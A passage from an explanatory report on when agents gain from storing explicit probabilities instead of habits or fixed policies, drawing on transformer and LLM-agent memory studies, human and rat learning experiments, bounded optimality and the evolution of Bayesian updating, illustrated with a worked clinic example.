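1. They store the plus and minus versions of a symbol at opposite ends of a line, further apart where children are more reliable.
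2. Attention takes roughly the average of the symbols seen so far. Two agreeing children give the same position on the line as one child, and two disagreeing children cancel out. At this stage the network records which way the evidence points, but not how much there is.
3. The last step before the output divides all the network's internal numbers by their overall size. That size is smaller after two children than after one, so the division magnifies the position on the line and roughly doubles the log-odds.

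Mohammadpour and Franke then moved the networks' internal state along this line by hand and looked at two forecasts together, one for the parent and one for the unseen child. Bayes' rule links them:

2 · P(child is plus) − 1 = (2 × 0.8 − 1) · (2 · P(parent is plus) − 1).

If the change raises the parent's probability from 0.8 to 0.941, the child's should rise from 0.68 to 0.765. Across the range tested, the two forecasts moved together approximately as the formula requires. This is better evidence than decoding alone that the network uses the information, because changing information it ignored would have had no effect, and changing some unrelated quantity would be unlikely to preserve the relationship between the two forecasts.

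The mechanism also worked, though imperfectly, in cases left out of training. Each network's training omitted forecasting the parent from both children for one set of symbols. When tested on those symbols, the network's log-odds were right after one child but less than doubled after two agreeing children. Its forecasts in such cases were about ten times further from the Bayesian ones than its forecasts overall, though still much better than random. Mohammadpour and Franke warn that their results don't transfer directly to large models. The same kind of test on the flight-recommending language models studied by Tsvilodub and colleagues gave only partial evidence of use for one model and almost none for the other.

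Some networks output a posterior. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers to read a data set and generate samples from the posterior for several common statistical models. On real data, the samples were similar in quality to those from standard methods. A statistician who used these samples to make a decision would be using explicit probabilities, however the transformer arrived at them. Here and in the other experiments, apart from those with bandits and flights, the networks only make forecasts, so the results give little evidence about whether an agent combines its probabilities with utilities.

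### Giving an agent explicit uncertainty

Another approach is to add probabilities to an agent and test whether it chooses better. In *Belief Memory*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with language-model agents, which often keep notes in an external memory during long tasks. If an online service times out several times, such an agent might note that the service has failed. It then avoids the service and never learns that the problem was temporary.

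Their system keeps up to several candidate conclusions about each matter, each with a number for how probable it is. When an observation supports a conclusion, the number rises by the rule

new = 1 − (1 − old) · (1 − strength),

up to a maximum of 0.99. The strength of the evidence is the language model's own estimate, between 0 and 1. A conclusion at 0.7 rises to 0.85 after evidence with a strength of 0.5. If an observation supports a rival conclusion, the number drops to 0.25.

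This isn't Bayes' rule, because the candidates' numbers needn't sum to 1 and the drop to 0.25 doesn't depend on how well established the conclusion was. On the clinic's test, a negative result divides the odds of sickness by nine, which would lower a physician's probability of sickness from 0.7 to 0.21, but from 0.99 only to 0.92. Liao and colleagues say the stored numbers are confidence scores for ranking and updating, not calibrated probabilities.

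The experiment compared the full system with two reduced versions, one that hid the numbers and one that kept only the most probable conclusion. The agents carried out tasks in a simulated household and answered questions about long conversations. The conversation score measures how much their answers overlap with the correct ones, up to a maximum of 100.

| What the agent gets from its memory | Household tasks completed | Conversation score |
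|---|---|---|
| Several conclusions with their numbers | 59.9% | 42.4 |
| Several conclusions without numbers | 51.8% | 28.5 |
| Only the most probable conclusion | 28.7% | 22.6 |

Keeping alternatives added more than showing the numbers did in the household (23 percentage points versus 8), but less in the conversations (6 versus 14). When the researchers planted 102 false conclusions and then supplied a mixture of sound and misleading observations, the system corrected nearly twice as many as a memory that stored single conclusions.

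The household figures are less reliable than they look. The comparison used a memory built from 1,500 recorded examples, the size at which the full system did best. It completed 52.5% of the tasks with 1,000 examples and 53.3% with 2,000, so changing the memory size lowered the completion rate almost as much as hiding the numbers did. The version with one conclusion may also be too weak a baseline for a fair comparison. Four of the six rival memory systems did better than its 28.7%, and the best of them, which stores no probabilities, reached 54.0%.

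Even if the benefit is real, it doesn't show that the agent treats the numbers as probabilities. The language model reads them along with the rest of its notes and then picks an act, and nothing in the system multiplies them by utilities. Its choice might depend only on which conclusion has the most support, in which case a ranked list would work as well. Replacing the numbers with ranks, or changing 0.9 to 0.6 while leaving the order the same, would help settle this. Liao and colleagues do show that an agent can benefit from explicit records of uncertainty without updating by Bayes' rule.

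### People who learn from ambiguous cues

Researchers can rarely edit a person's beliefs in this way, so they usually fit competing models to people's choices. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Uncertainty*, Ez-zizi and colleagues (2022) asked people to learn from rewards which response went with which cue. In one condition, the cues were hard to tell apart but the rewards were reliable. In another, the cues were clear but the rewards were partly random. The correct responses could also switch without warning.

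Suppose a participant is 70% confident that a blurred cue is A and 30% confident that it is B. She presses the left button and gets a reward of 1. Before the reward, her score for pressing left was 0.5 for each cue, and her step size is 0.2. If she ignores her doubt, she gives A all the credit, but if she keeps a belief state, she can divide the credit between the cues according to her confidence.

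| Learner | New score for A | New score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Credits only the cue she identified | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Divides the credit by confidence | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Participants generally learned the task despite the ambiguous cues and noticed when the correct responses switched. They did better with uncertain cues than with uncertain rewards, partly because they explored less and became better at telling the cues apart. A simple model that updated only the identified cue fitted their choices better than either a Bayesian model with belief states or a model that chose by sampling past experiences.

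So people can learn well under uncertainty about the state without apparently using that uncertainty to assign credit. The researchers compared only some models, and a different Bayesian model might have fitted better. The result also doesn't show that people lack information about their own uncertainty. A participant could know that a cue was blurred, and say so if asked, even if the process that adjusts her habits didn't use that information. Decoding studies have the reverse problem, because an experimenter can find the information but can't tell whether the agent uses it.

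### Habits that look like planning

The two-step task, used with people and animals, was designed to distinguish learners who plan with a model of their environment from those who only repeat actions that have been rewarded. In an animal version, a rat chooses between a left and a right lever. The left lever usually opens the upper food port and occasionally the lower one, and the right lever does the opposite. Each port gives food with a probability that changes from time to time.

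Trials with an unusual transition are revealing because a simple model-free learner and a planner respond to them differently. Suppose the rat presses left, the lower port opens, and it finds food there. A model-free learner becomes more likely to press left again, because pressing left led to food, while a planner becomes more likely to press right, because the right lever usually opens the lower port. An experimenter who sees the rat switch to the right lever may therefore conclude that it uses the transition probabilities.

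In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) used simulations to show that this conclusion can be wrong. A model-free learner with only four habits can produce the same choices if it treats the outcome of the previous trial as a cue.

| Previous outcome | Habit |
|---|---|
| Food at the upper port | Press left |
| No food at the upper port | Press right |
| Food at the lower port | Press right |
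| No food at the lower port | Press left |

The learner can acquire these habits by keeping running averages of its rewards. Suppose one port gives food 80% of the time and the other 20%. Either port is equally likely to be the better one, and the better port stays the same between two trials. Each lever opens its usual port 70% of the time and the other port 30% of the time. After the rat has found food at the lower port, that port is the better one with probability 0.8. Pressing right, which usually opens the lower port, then leads to the better port with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and to food with probability 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.2 = 0.572. Pressing left leads to food with probability 0.428. If the rat tries both levers often enough after this outcome, its average rewards approach 0.572 for right and 0.428 for left, so it learns to press right without having to store the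 0.8 or the 0.7.

Akam and colleagues describe another strategy that uses inference but not planning. The learner infers from recent rewards which port is currently better, and has a fixed habit for each possibility. It keeps something like a belief state but doesn't use the transition probabilities to choose a lever. Such strategies can look like planning even in analyses more sophisticated than a comparison of successive trials. This confusion is most likely after long training, which gives an animal time to learn what each outcome predicts.

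An experimenter can distinguish these possibilities by changing the environment in a way the old habits don't cover. She could swap the levers' usual ports and let the rat see the new transitions with no food available. When she puts food back, a planner should use the new transitions from its first choice, while a rat that relies on the four habits will press the wrong lever until the rewards retrain it. Psychologists have long used a similar contrast in tests that make a reward less valuable to an animal. A rat that failed the swap might still be a planner that hadn't learned the new transitions, so the experimenter would also have to check that it had.

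## When explicit probabilities repay their cost

A rat with four well-trained habits can match a planner until somebody changes what the levers do. Similarly, the clinic's nurse can rely on her card until the losses change. Suppose again that the drug proves dangerous, so the loss from treating a healthy patient rises from 2 to 30 and the treatment threshold rises from 1/6 to 0.75. A clinic that stores the posterior of 0.692 stops treating at once, because the posterior is now below the threshold. The one patient in five who is sick goes untreated, so the clinic expects to lose 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 per patient. A clinic that stores only the old policy keeps treating after positive results and expects to lose 0.02 × 10 + 0.08 × 30 = 2.6 per patient.

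The gap of 0.6 lasts until the second clinic changes its policy. Suppose it learns from running averages and has already treated 1,000 patients who tested positive. Its average loss is 0.62 for treating them and 6.92 for withholding treatment. The expected loss from treating is now 0.308 × 30 = 9.23, but the thousand old cases keep the average low. The clinic would have to treat about 2,700 more patients who tested positive before its average for treating passed 6.92. With a constant step size of 0.1, which gives older results less weight, the expected score passes 6.92 after only 13 patients. But these scores never settle. A single loss of 30 can move one by almost 3, so the clinic would sometimes switch policies because of bad luck.

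Thirteen positive results come from about 50 patients, so this faster learner loses 0.6 × 50 = 30 units before it catches up. If such a change happens once in every 1,000 patients, a calculation that avoids this 30-unit loss is worth up to 0.03 units per patient. If the losses never change, the calculation is worth nothing, because both clinics lose 0.36.

Stored probabilities can also mislead. Suppose half the patients are now sick and nobody has noticed. The true posterior after a positive result is 0.9, which is above the new threshold. The clinic that relies on 0.692 treats nobody and loses 5.0 per patient, while the nurse with the old card loses only 2.0. Explicit probabilities are useful when the agent learns the new utilities and its probabilities are still accurate.

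### What animals do when a reward loses its value

Psychologists change payoffs for animals in reward devaluation experiments. Bouton (2021) describes the usual design in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then pair the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which makes the rat sick, until the rat dislikes the pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and injections on separate days. Finally, both groups can press the lever again, but it no longer delivers anything, because a rat that received a disgusting pellet could learn from it to stop pressing.

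If the rats with the aversion press less than the controls, they must be using what they know about the result of pressing, which psychologists call goal-directed action. If they press just as much, even though they would refuse the pellet, they are acting out of habit.

Training can turn goal-directed actions into habits. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the final stage of training, some had two days of practice and others seven. Before each test, a mouse could drink as much as it liked of either the flavour it had been earning or the other one. Mice with two days of practice pressed less after drinking the flavour they had been earning than after drinking the other, but mice with seven days pressed equally in both cases. When the experimenters suppressed activity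 in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, the pressing of the mice with more practice again depended on which flavour they had drunk. This suggests that the habit had overridden their knowledge of the outcome without erasing it.

Habit formation depends on more than the amount of practice. In one of the experiments that Bouton reviews, rats could earn pellets only during a tone. Rats that earned a pellet during every tone formed a habit, while those that earned pellets during only half the tones remained goal-directed, even though the experimenters had matched the total number of rewards. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to their actions when they can predict the reward. This would make sense, since thinking again about an act with predictable results will seldom change the choice. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* describes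 a similar account, in which planning takes control when its gain in accuracy outweighs its slowness and its use of limited mental resources.

The evidence that practice has this effect on people is much weaker. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally. In *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026), Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues trained 107 students for one day or three, then turned one of two money rewards into a loss. The extra training made no difference. The devaluation tended to have been less effective for participants who kept responding for the devalued reward, some of whom had misunderstood the instructions. Earlier studies had devalued a snack by letting people eat their fill of it, but people who are full may still want to earn snacks for later. If they keep responding,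 they may be pursuing a goal that the experimenter overlooked rather than acting out of habit.

A rat can pass the devaluation test without any probabilities, because it only has to know that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. The test therefore shows whether an animal stores the outcome of an act separately from its value. The clinic also needs a number, because its choice depends on how 0.692 compares with 0.75.

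### What exact calculation costs

The clinic can calculate a posterior with a single division, but most problems have more unknowns. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers a robot with opinions about 50 logically independent propositions. These can be true or false in 2^50 combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Without further assumptions, the robot has to store a probability for each combination and revise them all when evidence arrives.

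Assuming independence makes the probabilities much easier to specify. If the clinic uses ten tests, there are 2,048 combinations of disease and results. If the tests err independently given whether the patient is sick, the prior and two error rates per test, 21 numbers in all, determine the probability of every combination.

A belief network extends this idea to more complicated cases, using a diagram with an arrow from one uncertain fact to another wherever the second depends directly on the first. Some networks allow quick calculation. Others are multiply connected, meaning that more than one path links the same two facts, as when a disease causes two symptoms that both affect a third. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, reports that exact inference in multiply connected networks is NP-hard in the worst case. An efficient method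 for all of them would also efficiently solve every problem whose answers are easy to check, and nobody has found such a method. Some of these networks may still be easy to solve, but Horvitz notes that medicine often needs multiply connected ones.

Planning requires further computation. Efficient algorithms can find the best policy if the agent sees the state of its environment and knows the transition probabilities. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) states that no efficient algorithm exists for the exact best policy if the agent sees only part of the state or doesn't know those probabilities. One source of difficulty is the number of possible histories. A patient who takes a test with two possible results every week for a year can produce 2^52 different records, and the best treatment now may depend on what the clinic would do after each possible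 sequence of later results.

An agent can often avoid exact calculation by sampling. Suppose a computer simulates patients using the clinic's prior and the test's error rates, keeps those who test positive, and treats the real patient if the share of them who are sick is above the threshold. The true share is 0.692, and the table shows how often the computer would make the wrong choice.

| Simulated patients kept | Wrong choice, threshold 1/6 | Wrong choice, threshold 0.75 |
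|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.36 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | less than 0.0001 |

Ten simulated patients are plenty for the original drug. For the dangerous one, the posterior is close to the threshold and the computer needs many more. But a wrong choice there loses only 9.23 − 6.92 = 2.31 units, so going from 100 simulated patients to 1,000 gains about 0.2 units per positive result. If running the extra simulation loses more than that, the clinic should accept the errors. More generally, Horvitz points out that under time pressure an approximation can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis.

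This simple kind of sampling becomes slow when there are many observations. With ten tests, only about one simulated patient in 170,000 would match a particular sequence of five positive and five negative results.

The clinic can also do the inference in advance. The ministry could print posteriors on the nurse's card instead of acts: "positive: 0.692; negative: 0.027". When the drug changes, she divides the new loss H by 10 + H to get the threshold and compares it with the posterior for the patient's test result. She can respond to any change in H by using the stored probabilities, without Bayes' rule, because somebody else has done the updating. Each extra test doubles the length of the card. A trained network can replace it, like the transformers that Reuter and colleagues trained to produce samples from a posterior. Most of the computation for inference then happens during training, and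 the network may make errors on cases unlike those it trained on.

### The best program for a given machine

An agent that accounts for the effort of calculating has to decide how much to calculate, and that decision takes effort too. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of an agent who can turn left, turn right, or sit down and work out which turn is better. If the effort of thinking lowers utility, sitting down generally has a lower expected utility than one of the two turns, but the agent may not know which one.

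Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid this regress by judging programs instead of individual choices. Suppose a designer has a machine M and a probability p(E) for each environment E in which it might run. A program l is bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher value of

Σ p(E) · V(l, M, E), summed over the environments E,

where V is the utility of what happens when M runs l in E. Slow thinking lowers V because the world moves on in the meantime. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find perfect moves, but it would lose on time. The bounded-optimal program for the same computer plays worse moves and wins more games.

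A bounded-optimal program need not compute expected utilities. The utility function is part of the designer's problem, and Russell and Subramanian say that an agent may represent it but doesn't have to. The same is true of the probabilities p(E).

They prove which program is best in some simple cases. Suppose the designer has several decision procedures, each with an expected reward q and a running time t, and each unit of time reduces the reward by c. The best program then runs only the procedure with the highest q − c · t. If there is a fixed deadline instead, it runs the procedure with the highest q among those that finish in time.

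For the dangerous drug, suppose the clinic can either follow the old card immediately and lose 2.6, or spend five minutes calculating and lose 2.0, not counting the delay. Calculating is better if each minute of delay adds less than 0.12 to the loss. For the original drug, both procedures lose 0.36, so the card is better if delay adds any loss at all.

This standard still uses expected utility, and the designer has to find the best program. Russell and Subramanian do so for a simplified mail-sorting machine, but not for chess. The search may be harder than any single decision the program will make. It is most worthwhile when the program will run many times, because the designer has to do it only once.

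### Whether conditionalising can save effort

So far, this report has treated updating as something that uses resources, but Schulz argues in *The Logic and Pragmatics of the Representation and Alteration of Beliefs* that conditionalisation can save them. Suppose a physician decides before a test that she will treat the patient if the result is positive, and the nurse prepares a dose. If the result is positive but the physician's opinion shifts in some unplanned way and she sends the patient home, they have wasted the dose and the time spent planning. If she conditionalises, her credence after the result equals her earlier credence conditional on that result, so her plan still looks right to her. Her colleagues can also predict what she will do and prepare for it.

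Schulz claims only that the rule tends to have these benefits when the environment is largely stable, little time passes between planning and acting, and the agent's desires stay much the same. He accepts that someone whose whole picture of the world is wrong may need to break with her earlier thinking.

The argument is persuasive against erratic changes of mind, but it gives less support to Bayes' rule. The cautious physician who always planned to adopt a credence of 0.5 after a positive result could prepare for that just as well, and a nurse with a card wastes no doses either. Agents avoid this waste by carrying out the plan they prepared for. Conditionalisation is one way to ensure that they do, but an agent still has to weigh the waste avoided against the effort of calculating.

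### Whether natural selection favours Bayesian updating

If updating had a net benefit in nature, we might expect animals to have evolved to do it. Okasha examines this in *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, using the example of an animal looking for food where there are snakes and leopards. The table shows how many offspring the animal gains from each act.

| Act | No predator (probability 1/2) | Snake (1/3) | Leopard (1/6) |
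|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb a tree | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 |

A signal shows whether a predator is near, but not which kind. The animal should stay put if there is no predator. If there is one, it is twice as likely to be a snake as a leopard, so climbing gains 8/3 offspring on average and fleeing gains 4/3. Overall, an animal that climbs when a predator is near averages 6.33 offspring. One that flees instead, to be sure of at least one offspring, averages 5.67, and one that ignores the signal averages 5.

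Okasha proves that a policy has the highest expected number of offspring if and only if, for each signal, it picks an act with the highest expected number given that signal. The algebra is the same as for the clinic's policies, and the result again concerns only what the animal does. The animal could follow the best policy by conditionalising on accurate beliefs or by an inborn reflex to climb in response to the warning. Okasha warns against confusing the two and leaves open when evolution would produce each kind of animal.

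The argument also assumes that selection favours the highest expected number of offspring. This holds if the population is large and its members face separate risks, as when one animal meets a snake and another doesn't. It can fail if they share a risk, such as a harsh winter. Suppose mild and harsh years are equally common. A bold type leaves 4 offspring per animal in a mild year and 0.2 in a harsh one, while a careful type leaves 1.5 and 1.2. The bold type has the higher average, 2.1 against 1.35. But over one mild and one harsh year, its population shrinks by 20% (4 × 0.2 = 0.8), while the careful type's grows by 80% (1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8).

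Okasha notes that when animals share risks, one that updates in some non-Bayesian way might have more descendants. Theorists can restore the Bayesian result by counting an animal's offspring as a share of the population's. But an animal is unlikely to know how the rest of the population is doing, so Okasha concludes that the case for the evolution of Bayesian updating is "not watertight".

The payoffs in his example don't account for the offspring an animal would lose by having a brain that can update. While snakes remain twice as common as leopards, a reflex to climb works as well as such a brain. If the proportions were reversed, an animal would gain 5.83 offspring by fleeing and 5.67 by climbing. An animal that tracked the proportions would therefore gain only 0.17 offspring by switching to fleeing, and its larger brain would be worth having only if it reduced the number of offspring by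 less than that.

### Conditions that favour each method

| | Fixed card or plan | Learning from rewards | Stored probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Stable | Stable or slowly changing | Changing, if the agent is told the new values |
| Experience | The designer already has it | Plentiful, with cheap mistakes | Scarce, or with costly mistakes |
| Possible observations | Few | Few, or easy to group | Many, if the agent knows how they are related |

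A clinic that knows the test's reliability and the costs can choose well for its first patient, without first learning from mistakes. After thousands of patients, this advantage is small if nothing has changed, and the clinic may prefer to compare two averages or print a card.

An agent with a lot of experience can still have little for each possible observation. Ten tests give 1,024 combinations of results. A clinic that has seen 10,000 patients has on average fewer than ten for each combination, and it has to divide those between two acts. If it later learns which patients were sick, it can instead use all 10,000 to estimate the 21 numbers that determine every posterior, including the posteriors for combinations it has never seen.

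This works only if the tests err independently. Suppose the second test merely repeats the first because the laboratory runs both on the same contaminated sample. After two positive results, a physician who assumes independence calculates a posterior of 0.162/0.170, or 0.95, but the correct figure is still 0.692. She therefore gives the dangerous drug to patients who should not have it and loses 9.23 on each instead of 6.92. A clinic that tracked the average loss from each act after two positive results would eventually discover the mistake, even if it never found out the cause.
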